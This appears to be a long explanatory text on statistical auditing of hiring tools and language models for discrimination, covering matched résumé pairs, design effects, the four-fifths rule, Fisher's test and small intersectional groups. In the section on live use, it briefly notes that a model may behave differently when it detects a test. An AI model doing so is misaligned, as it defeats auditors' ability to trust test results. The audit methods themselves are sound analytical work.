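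Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The standard error was 0.17 points for this gap and 0.30 points for the gap between men and women, even though the data were the same and half the names were female. The main reason is that Kline and colleagues balanced race, but not sex, within each pair of applications. Without the pairing, they would have needed about three times as many applications to measure the racial gap as precisely.

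Judging a single firm was much harder, since even the full design provided only 1,000 applications per firm. Kline and colleagues calculated the gap in contact rates at each vacancy, then tested whether the firm's average gap was above zero. Thirty-one firms had p-values below 0.05, compared with about five expected by chance alone. They kept 23 of these firms, a group in which the expected share of false alarms was at most 5%.

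The results did not show that the other 85 firms were fair. From the distribution of p-values, Kline and colleagues estimated that at least 61% of the 108 firms, or about 66, discriminated against Black applicants, although a more cautious calculation allowed for as few as 40%. On the main estimate, the study failed to identify more than 40 discriminating firms. The standard error for the 23 identified firms was typically about 2 points. With that standard error, a firm with the average gap of 2.1 points would have a p-value below 0.05 only a little over a quarter of the time.

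Kline and colleagues also used the results for all the firms to improve the estimate for each one. This method, called empirical Bayes, moves a noisy estimate towards what is typical of the other firms, and moves it further when the standard error is larger. One firm's observed gap of 9.5 points became 8.4, while another firm, with a larger standard error, went from 7.3 points to 4.5. In a simple version of the method, even a firm with an observed gap of zero and a standard error of 2 points would receive an estimate of about 1.1 points, because most similar firms favour white applicants.

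Kline, Rose and Walters (*A Discrimination Report Card*, 2023) later graded 97 of the firms, placing one below another only when the evidence for that order was strong enough. They could justify only four grades when they included information about industries. They expected about 5% of pairs of firms to be in the wrong order, but the grades' correlation with the firms' true ranks was only 0.32. An auditor who can send 1,000 applications per company should therefore expect to identify the worst companies but be unable to rank many of the others.

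### Matched résumés for language models

Queries to a language model are cheap, so auditors can collect far more pairs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models with 24,024 pairs. They paired fictitious candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white, and asked the model whether to give each candidate a phone interview for a real job posting. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models.

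These gaps would be very hard to detect without matching. GPT-4o-mini advanced about 48% of candidates and made different decisions for the two names in 908 pairs, favouring the white name in 381 and the Black name in 527. McNemar's test gives a z of 4.8 for this 0.6-point gap, whereas two independent samples of the same size would give a z of 1.3. The large sample also makes some of the clean results informative. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.5 points in favour of Black names to 0.2 points in favour of white names, which rules out any large average effect of the names on this task.

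Auditors who test only names learn little about the effects of other signals. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and ethnic group, and asked five models for salary estimates, job suggestions and short recommendations. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. In all ten combinations, the male versions received higher average salary estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately on 300 résumés, names, titles and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where their effect was detectable, and the wording explained the rest. An auditor who changes several things at once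 can measure their combined effect, but shouldn't attribute all of it to gender.

The choice of signal can change the direction of the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers.

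The format of the question matters too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In one format, they showed a model the same application under four names and asked it to rank them, allowing ties. The models tied all four every time. They also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. McNemar's test uses only pairs in which the decisions differ, so it cannot detect a difference between groups when every pair is tied.

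For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran based their conclusions about ranking on applications of varying quality, with equally strong applications in each group. They also stated what the audit could have missed. For hiring, it ruled out a ranking penalty against Black applicants as large as 0.067 positions, the biggest penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. For lending and triage, the smallest penalties it could detect were 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively, so those results are inconclusive by the same standard.

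One of their extra checks shows how easily matching can fail. When they reworded the instructions, the results seemed to turn against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. This happened because that part of the test used different applications for the two groups. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

### When 1,000 pairs are worth 290

The calculation for McNemar's test treats pairs as independent. Auditors often create pairs by inserting many names into a few templates, such as 20 standard résumés. If a name matters more in some templates than in others, pairs from the same template tend to give similar results, and each additional pair provides less new information. The design effect measures how much this correlation inflates the variance:

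design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. For matched cases, the relevant results are the differences within pairs, since anything that affects both versions equally has already cancelled out. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would carry as much information.

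Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the earlier example come from 20 templates with 50 pairs each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the effective sample size is 1,000/3.45, or about 290. The z of 2.6 falls to 1.4, and the 3-point gap is no longer significant. Ignoring the correlation would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 29%.

Treating the pairs as independent can also cause false reassurance. Suppose the auditor observes no gap, with 65 pairs favouring each version, and wants to show that B is at most 3 points worse off. If the pairs were independent, the upper limit for the gap would be 1.9 points, and the system would pass. With the design effect included, the limit is 3.5 points, so the auditor can't clear the system.

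With 20 templates and ρ at 0.05, the effective sample size can never exceed 20/0.05 = 400, however many names the auditor inserts. If the auditor writes 200 templates and uses five pairs from each, the 1,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 830. Vohra and Ravikiran had 480 versions of applications in each field but only 12 underlying profiles, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their findings generalise.

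A simple remedy is to average the results within each template and treat each average as one observation. Gao and colleagues did this with job postings, each of which supplied four pairs, and their main conclusions held. With only 20 templates, the auditor should also use the t distribution, which requires a somewhat larger difference for significance.

Repeated answers to one prompt are correlated in the same way. Kaur cites a safety test in which Anthropic sampled five answers from its Claude 2 model for each of 328 prompts, so the 1,640 answers were not independent observations. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. That result can be used to estimate how many prompts can produce such an answer, but not how many answers are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

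### From test inputs to live use

An auditor cannot use test results to put a limit on a system's failure rate in use without assuming some link between the test inputs and the inputs in use. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 English test questions without a harmful reply but always fails on questions in Thai. If 30% of questions in use are in Thai, the failure rate in use is at least 30%. Kaur makes the general point that the failures may all lie among inputs that are almost absent from the test but common in use.

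An average gap of zero can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose half the test cases concern clerical jobs, where a tool favours women by 4 points, and half concern technical jobs, where it favours men by 4 points. The average gap across the test cases is zero, but if 90% of real applications are for technical jobs, the tool favours men by 3.2 points in use.

An auditor can draw conclusions about live use in several ways. A random sample of live inputs needs the weakest assumption, that future use will resemble the period sampled. An auditor who knows the mix of real inputs can instead reweight the test results to match it. In the hiring example, this would correct the average but reduce 1,000 test cases to an effective sample of about 610, because half the cases would get little weight. For failure rates, an auditor can also set a limit on how much the mix of inputs in use differs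 from the mix in the test. If no kind of input is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the test's, so an upper limit of 1% in the test becomes 5% in use. This assumes that the system responds to each kind of input in the same way in both settings, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Kaur measured how closely some well-known safety tests resemble ordinary use. She compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055.

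This shows that the benchmarks cover a narrow range of requests and do not represent everyday traffic, which is unsurprising because their designers wanted to imitate people who misuse a model. Kaur emphasises that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison cannot be used to measure how far the benchmarks are from deliberate attacks. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks suitable for measuring this. Auditors also need to know whether the model fails equally often on both kinds of input, and similarity of text is only indirect evidence of that.

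The results of bias tests also depend on the test cases used. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared contrived tests of bias with tests based on realistic tasks, and found that even the results from different realistic tasks were largely uncorrelated. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the hiring prompts included realistic context. The resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, and an audit using prompts without that context might have cleared those systems.

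Live samples also have a weakness, low power. If only 2% of conversations reveal the user's group, an auditor who reads 10,000 will have 200 usable ones, divided between groups. These users will also have asked different questions, so the comparison is unmatched. Where the company permits it, the auditor can take real inputs from the logs, change only the group signal and submit both versions. This combines the power of matching with a realistic mix of cases, although it still measures only the effect of that signal.

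### Updates after the audit

Even a representative sample describes only the system that produced it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. Language models decided whether and how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's gender, origin and university varied. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, whereas New York accepts a hiring audit for up to a year.

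An old audit may still indicate what to look for, but not reliably. All the models Facchini tested, old and new, favoured founders from elite universities, but in the audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap reversed between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

A repeat audit needs enough power to detect a change since the first. If an auditor runs 1,000 new pairs after an update, the standard error of the estimated change is about 1.4 times that of either audit. With the figures in the earlier example, the auditor could reliably detect only a change of about 4.5 points or more. Rerunning the original cases usually gives more power, because each case is compared with its own earlier result.

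### Data that the company chooses

A company can produce a clean result, sometimes unintentionally, by choosing which data the auditor sees. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 applicants in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. Before handing over the records, the company removes 60 rejected applicants from group B because their files are incomplete. Group B's selection rate rises from 40% to just over 45%, and the gap falls to less than 5 points.

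A company's choice of which systems to show an auditor has a similar effect. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier study, funded by pymetrics, in which outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. If one in ten of a company's models is faulty, seven models chosen at random will all be sound 48% of the time. The auditor cannot calculate this probability if the company chooses the models.

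The auditor should choose the period, systems and cases, preferably at random from a complete list. Comparing the number of records with an independent total, such as the employer's own count of applicants, can reveal missing records. If the company insists on selecting the data, the auditor can still report the results, but should say who selected the data and limit the verdict to them.

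## Applying the four-fifths rule and significance tests

Once the auditor has the data, they must decide whether the gap between two groups' selection rates counts as a finding. Auditors of hiring tools mostly borrow their methods from US employment law. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for a requirement that disproportionately excludes a group and is unrelated to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this exclusionary effect disparate impact or adverse impact, and courts and agencies have needed ways to measure it since then.

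The usual methods are the four-fifths rule, the "two standard deviations" test and Fisher's exact test. They can disagree about the same applicants. Suppose a screening tool produces these results:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Group B | 30 | 13 | 43.3% |

### Three verdicts on 130 applicants

The four-fifths rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

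impact ratio = 0.433/0.60 = 0.72.

Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and New York City's hiring audits report the same ratio. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool fails with a ratio of 0.72. If it had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the tool would have passed. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size, so the same selection rates would give 0.72 with 30 applicants or 30,000.

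The second method is associated with *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a 1977 case about the hiring of Black teachers near St. Louis. The Supreme Court compared the number hired with the number to expect if the district had hired at random from the area's qualified teachers. If a share p of the labour market belongs to the group, n random hires will include np of its members on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For x actual hires,

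z = (x − np)/√(np(1 − p)).

The Court regarded a shortfall of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that hiring was random with respect to race. The district had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405. *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984) reports the parties' competing figures for the Black share of qualified teachers, 15.4% with the city of St. Louis included and 5.7% without it. The result depended on which labour market was used. The 15.4% figure gives an expected 62 Black teachers and a z of −6.5, while the 5.7% figure gives 23 and a z of −1.7, which is within two standard deviations.

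An auditor who knows who applied can compare the two groups directly:

z = (p_A − p_B)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)),

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, here 73/130 or 56%. The test pools the groups because its null hypothesis is that they share one rate. The gap of 16.7 percentage points is 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the tool passes.

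Fisher's exact test avoids the normal approximation. Imagine drawing the 73 selected applicants from a hat containing all 130 names. The probability that exactly x of them come from group B is

P(x) = C(30, x) × C(100, 73 − x)/C(130, 73),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding up the probabilities for 13 or fewer gives 0.08. For a two-sided test, the auditor also adds the outcomes in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one, here 21 or more. The resulting p-value is 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the z-test, and the tool passes again.

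A confidence interval for the ratio explains the disagreement. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√((1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B)) ≈ 0.22,

which gives a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.12. The tool may select people from group B at less than half the rate of group A, or slightly more often. Neither "adverse impact" nor "no adverse impact" describes these data, and the auditor should report the comparison as unresolved.

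With more data or a larger gap, the methods often agree. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court case, 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates passed a promotion exam. The ratio of pass rates was 0.68, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, and the gap was more than 3.7 standard errors.

### Error rates with 100 and 30 applicants

The four-fifths rule flags a tool when group B's selection rate divided by group A's is below 0.8. If the tool truly selects both groups at 50%, and the audit covers 100 applicants in group A and 30 in group B, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of 0.21. A ratio of 0.8 is 1.07 standard errors below equality, so the auditor would wrongly flag this fair tool in about 14% of audits. An exact calculation gives 15%.

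If the true rates are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, the z-test detects the 15-point gap only 31% of the time. The table shows how often each rule leads the auditor to report that group B is worse off. The z-test's false-alarm rate is 2.5% because in the other 2.5% of cases the auditor would wrongly report that group A is worse off.

| Rule | 100 and 30 applicants, both rates 50% | 100 and 30 applicants, rates 60% and 45% | 1,000 and 300 applicants, both rates 50% | 1,000 and 300 applicants, rates 60% and 45% |
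|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 | 15% | 62% | under 0.1% | 83% |
| Significant z-test | 2.5% | 31% | 2.5% | over 99% |
| Both | 2.5% | 31% | under 0.1% | 83% |

The four-fifths rule detects the gap more often than the z-test in the small audit, but only because it flags so many gaps, real or not. It also performs worse when a tool is more selective. If both true selection rates are 10%, the expected number of selections in group B is only three, and its ratio falls below 0.8 in about 39% of audits.

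Statisticians noticed these problems within a year of the rule's adoption. In *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979), Greenberg calculated both kinds of error for two and three groups over a range of true passing rates. He concluded that the rule would miss many cases of discrimination and would flag fair practices a substantial fraction of the time.

A significance test raises fewer false alarms than the rule but still misses most of the problems the rule misses. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared the false-alarm rates and power of several tests. All of them had low power in small samples, where Collins and Morris judged significance testing to be of limited value. The ordinary z-test did reasonably well compared with the others, except in extremely small samples. Upton's 1982 variant, which multiplies z by √((N −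 1)/N) for N applicants in total, kept slightly closer to the intended false-alarm rate in some conditions. Such refinements can't fix the low power of an audit of 30 people. In the example above, Upton's correction changes z by less than half a percent.

### Requiring a low ratio and a significant gap

The four-fifths rule comes from a California regulation that required both a low ratio and statistical significance. According to *What Happened in Hazelwood*, compliance officers had trouble running significance tests properly in the field, so the tests came to play a much smaller role.

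The federal Uniform Guidelines make the four-fifths ratio the general rule but allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 may still show adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. *What Happened in Hazelwood* instead treats the rule as a double requirement. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, object that the Guidelines recommend an arbitrary rule of thumb without discussing significance tests or power. They are right that the Guidelines never mention power, but the exceptions do refer to statistical significance.

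The second exception can create false reassurance. In the small audit, nearly every significant gap also has a ratio below 0.8, so requiring both is almost the same as requiring significance alone. The auditor therefore passes the tool with the 15-point gap 69% of the time. In the large audit, the outcome depends on the ratio instead, and the auditor passes the faulty tool 17% of the time because its true ratio of 0.75 is close to the 0.8 limit.

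It is reasonable to require both a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference before alleging adverse impact. Clearing a tool, however, requires a non-inferiority test, which the tool passes only if the lower confidence limit for the ratio is above 0.8. If both groups have a true selection rate of 50%, this test needs about 250 people per group for 80% power. If both rates are 10%, it needs more than 2,200 per group. With 100 applicants in one group, 30 in the other, and a true rate of 50% in both, the tool would pass only about 28% of the time.

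Hiring decisions are often not independent, which *What Happened in Hazelwood* gives as another reason to distrust significance alone. In one of its examples, an employer accepts 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, a gap of 2.83 standard errors. If the employer had instead accepted or rejected applicants in clusters of four, there would be only 25 independent decisions per group, and the gap would be 1.41 standard errors. An auditor loses effective sample size in the same way by putting many names into one résumé template.

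### Fisher's test and the dispute over fixed margins

Fisher's test treats the number of applicants in each group and the total number selected as fixed. These totals are called margins. Auditors always know the group sizes before the tool makes any decisions, but whether the number selected is fixed depends on how the employer uses the tool. If an employer with ten vacancies asks for the ten best applicants, that number can't vary. Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) makes this assumption and calculates exact probabilities of both errors under it. But an employer who advances everyone with a score above 70 might have advanced 60 or 80 of the 130 applicants instead of 73.

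The test is conservative, meaning that its real false-alarm rate is usually below the stated one, because the data can take only certain values. If ten people apply from each group and the tool selects ten in total, a split of seven and three has a p-value of 0.18, and a split of eight and two has a p-value of 0.023. No possible split has a p-value in between. An auditor who reports problems at the 5% level is therefore using a 2.3% test, which has lower power.

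Defenders of Fisher's test argue that the total selected contains almost no information about the difference between the groups, so holding it fixed loses little information. Fixing the total also removes the need to know the selection rate that the groups would share if the tool were fair. *What Happened in Hazelwood* calls Fisher's test the appropriate procedure for fixed margins and cites a theorem that it is the most powerful of all unbiased tests. But the theorem applies only to a version that nobody would accept in an audit, because it settles borderline results at random to bring the false-alarm rate up to exactly 5%.

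Critics reply that when the total could have varied, the auditor should take the other possible totals into account. This allows many more possible results, so a test's false-alarm rate can come closer to 5% without randomising. Collins and Morris recommend against both Fisher's test and Yates's correction, which makes the z-test behave much like Fisher's, because both had overly low false-alarm rates and substantially less power than the uncorrected z-test. With groups of 100 and 30 applicants and true selection rates of 60% and 45%, Fisher's test detects the gap only about a quarter of the time.

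The critics have the better case for tools that use a cut-off score. With a fixed number of vacancies, changing the test often gains little. In the example with ten selections, the same splits are significant under both the z-test and Fisher's test. Either way, the auditor should choose the test before seeing the data, because a company that could choose afterwards would have a reason to prefer the less powerful one. A pass under Fisher's test is slightly weaker evidence of fairness than a pass under the z-test.

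### Which group to compare with

The four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest observed rate, which depends partly on chance. Even with two groups, this roughly doubles the false alarms. In the audit with 100 applicants in group A and 30 in group B, both with true rates of 50%, group B's ratio falls below 0.8 about 15% of the time. In another 13% of audits, group B has the higher observed rate and group A's ratio falls below 0.8. An auditor who follows the rule as written will therefore find adverse impact against one of the groups in about 28% of audits of this fair tool.

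The bias grows with the number of groups, because the highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high and the lowest too low. Suppose a tool selects five groups at the same true rate of 50%, with 100 applicants in each. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 56% and the lowest 44%, a ratio of 0.79. About half of such audits will report at least one group as below the four-fifths threshold. Greenberg calculated, for up to ten groups, how many applicants each group needs for the expected lowest rate to reach four fifths of the expected highest. At a true rate of 50%, each group needs about 110 applicants if there are five groups and 190 if there are ten.

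Very small groups make the least reliable benchmarks. If the tool in the first table had also assessed five applicants from a group C and selected four, group C's 80% selection rate would become the benchmark. Group A's ratio would then be 0.75, and the auditor would report adverse impact against the largest group based on the results of five people.

The auditor can avoid this by choosing the reference group in advance, often the largest, or by comparing each group with all other applicants combined. However, a fixed reference group may not be the most favoured, and the audit could then miss a disparity that the original rule would have caught. For example, if the true selection rates are 50% for the reference group, 45% for a second group and 60% for a third, the second group's ratio is 0.90 against the reference but 0.75 against the third. An auditor who wants to keep the group with the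 highest rate as the benchmark can simulate many audits of a fair tool with the same group sizes, and report a problem only when the lowest ratio in the real audit is lower than in 95% of the simulated ones.

### When every gap is significant

Significance tests have the opposite weakness in very large audits, where they can flag gaps too small to matter. With a million applicants in each group and selection rates near 50%, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is statistically significant, although the impact ratio is 0.997. Some vendors of hiring software process applications on that scale. When setting the tolerance, the auditor has to judge how large a gap must be to have practical significance, because no amount of data can settle that question.

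Shoben, a legal scholar, proposed in 1978 that a significance test should replace the four-fifths rule because it accounts for sample size. *What Happened in Hazelwood* opposes this and describes an employer with 320 Black and 320 white applicants whose test has true pass rates of 65% and 70%, respectively. This employer would fail a significance test about 23% of the time, but would fail the four-fifths rule less than 1% of the time, since the true ratio is 0.93. With many more applicants, the employer would fail the significance test almost every time. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether a 5-point gap should count as discrimination, which statistics can't settle.

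Courts have sometimes distinguished statistical significance from practical significance. In a 1979 case against Southwestern Bell, 248 of 277 Black clerks passed a promotion test, compared with 453 of 469 white clerks, an impact ratio of 0.93. The gap was 3.94 standard errors, but the trial court did not consider it substantial, and the appeals court agreed.

The ratio makes that gap look small partly because most people passed. About 10.5% of Black clerks and 3.4% of white clerks failed, so Black clerks failed about three times as often. In an earlier case against another employer, a rule against hiring people with criminal convictions excluded 174 of 3,282 Black applicants and 118 of 5,206 white applicants. The impact ratio of eligibility rates was 0.97, yet the court found adverse impact and ruled for the plaintiff.

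A screening tool that advances at least 80% of every group always passes the four-fifths rule, however unevenly it rejects people. If it advances 99% of one group and 81% of another, it rejects the second group at 19 times the rate of the first, but the ratio of selection rates is still 0.82. When a tool rejects few people, the auditor should therefore also report the ratio of rejection rates. Alternatively, the auditor can report the odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds of selection, p/(1 − p), and measures the same disparity whether the auditor counts selections or rejections.

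Small gaps can still matter at scale. If a million people from group B apply, a 1-point gap means 10,000 fewer selections, even though the ratio may be 0.98. The auditor should therefore consider the size of the deployment when setting the tolerance, and report the number of people affected alongside the gap.

### The Guidelines in 2026

The federal government is now abandoning the Guidelines. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII against private employers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes alone, which pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Under this reading, Title VII covers only practices that reflect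 a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. A plaintiff would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. The employer would need to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, followed it with an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but keeps the requirement that selection procedures be job-related. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and has limited practical effect on private employers.

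The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines too. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency aimed to issue a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026, so the Guidelines remained in place.

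Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal Title VII, whose disparate-impact provisions Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, as the National Law Review points out, and some states and cities have their own standards. The Guidelines never had the binding force of a statute. The EEOC (2026) says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

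This dispute is about which disparities should make an employer liable, not how often a ratio falls below 0.8 by chance, which can be calculated. The opinion does not discuss the four-fifths rule or significance tests, but it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, and anyone who uses them for that purpose has to rule out chance first. A significance test addresses only chance, which is one of three possible causes of a disparity given in *Palmer v. Shultz*, a 1987 appeals court decision that Cascio and Aguinis quote. The other two are unlawful discrimination and a legitimate factor.

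The EEOC also plans to rescind the requirement that employers keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. It needs a separate rule to do this, with a public comment period. This less prominent proposal could affect audits more, because an auditor can replace the four-fifths rule with a better test but can't run any test of past outcomes if the employer has stopped recording which group each applicant belongs to.

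## Testing small intersecting groups

An audit that compares groups on one attribute at a time, such as race or sex, can miss unequal treatment of people with a particular combination of attributes. Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for discrimination against Black women that, she argued, cannot be understood in terms of race or gender alone. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) cites a well-known case in which commercial gender classification software made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with other groups. To find such problems, an auditor has to test each combination separately, and each contains fewer people.

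### Equal by race and by sex, but not for Black women

Suppose a hiring tool produces these results for 500 applicants:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12 of 40 (30%) | 38 of 60 (63%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| White | 88 of 160 (55%) | 112 of 240 (47%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

The tool selects Black and white applicants at the same rate, and women and men at the same rate. But it selects only 30% of Black women, compared with 52% of everyone else. That difference is 2.6 standard errors, so a direct test would detect it. It does not show in the totals because higher selection rates for Black men and white women offset the low rate for Black women.

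Such exact balance is unusual, but combining groups can also shrink a gap enough that a test will probably miss it. Suppose the tool's true selection rate is 30% for Black women and 50% for everyone else. With the same numbers of applicants, the racial gap is 8 points and the gap between the sexes is 4 points. A z-test detects the racial gap about 30% of the time and the gap between the sexes about 14% of the time. A test of Black women against everyone else has 69% power, even though the smaller group has only 40 people. An auditor who uses broad groups to keep the samples large can therefore have less power.

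Every added attribute multiplies the number of cells, leaving fewer people in each. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 cells, and a yes-or-no question about disability makes 80. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, excluding age. Dividing 100,000 people evenly among those cells would leave about 39 in each.

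In real data, intersecting groups are far from equal in size. Herlihy and colleagues used records of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, eight had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, calculated how statistical power falls as groups are defined by more attributes. The audit covered 158 groups of patients in a test set of about 50,000 intensive-care admissions. The sample was large enough for adequate power in 75% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. The audit measured disagreement between two models that predict deaths, but an auditor of unequal treatment would face the same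 shortage of patients.

### The resolution limit

Below a certain size, a group cannot produce a significant result however badly the tool treats it. Suppose the tool selects a share s of everyone else, and the auditor knows s exactly. If the tool treats a group of n people the same way, it will select none of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. A two-sided 5% test allows 2.5% in each direction, so even total rejection is significant only if

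(1 − s)ⁿ ≤ 0.025.

| Selection rate for everyone else | Smallest group in which total rejection is significant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 17 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 5% | 72 |
| 2% | 183 |

If a tool selects 10% of applicants and 20 Native American women apply, no result can show that it disadvantages them. With 36 applicants, an audit can detect a disadvantage only if the tool rejects all of them. If the tool selects the group at half the usual rate, it will reject all 36 only 16% of the time, so the audit will miss the problem 84% of the time.

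The limit is much lower for favourable treatment. At a selection rate of 10%, a fair tool would select both members of a two-person group only 1% of the time, so that result would be statistically significant. When a tool is selective, an auditor can therefore find that it favours tiny groups but not that it disadvantages them.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) describe this limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* and propose a test that adapts to group size. The test compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's. If there are at least 30 selections and 30 rejections both inside and outside the group, the auditor divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error and uses the normal approximation, as in earlier examples.

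In small groups, that approximation can fail badly. The usual formula estimates the sampling variance as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed selection rate and n is the group's size, so if the tool selects nobody, the estimated variance is zero. In one of Ferrara and colleagues' tests, a model predicted who had a high income, and one group contained two girls under 18. The normal approximation gave a 95% interval of 19.2 to 20.4 points for the gap against them, which is far too narrow for a sample of two.

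For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method instead. Each person is either selected or rejected and either inside or outside the group, which gives four categories. The auditor starts with a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of four probabilities as equally plausible. Because the counts follow a multinomial distribution, the auditor updates the prior by adding each count to its starting value of 1. The auditor then draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, calculates the gap in each, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation. The range includes zero for the two girls, running from 19 points against them to 49 points in their favour, but not for the 40 Black women in the first table, for whom it runs from roughly 5 to 35 points against them.

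The prior noticeably affects estimates for the smallest groups. It works like one extra selection and one extra rejection, so the estimated selection rate for the two girls is (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, compared with about 20% for everyone else. The estimate therefore slightly favours the girls, even though the model selected neither of them. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data instead, one version gave a range from 24 points against the girls to 4 points in their favour.

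This method reduces false alarms but not false reassurance, because it still presumes exact parity and a very small group will nearly always pass. Ferrara and colleagues compared it with a fixed 10-point limit on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the fixed limit indicated a violation in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. A test with almost no power would also be consistent, so the consistency they present as an advantage may not be one.

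Above the limit, power improves gradually. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a classifier that correctly identified 85% of positive cases in a very large reference group and 70% in each small group. The table shows how often a significance test detected this 15-point gap.

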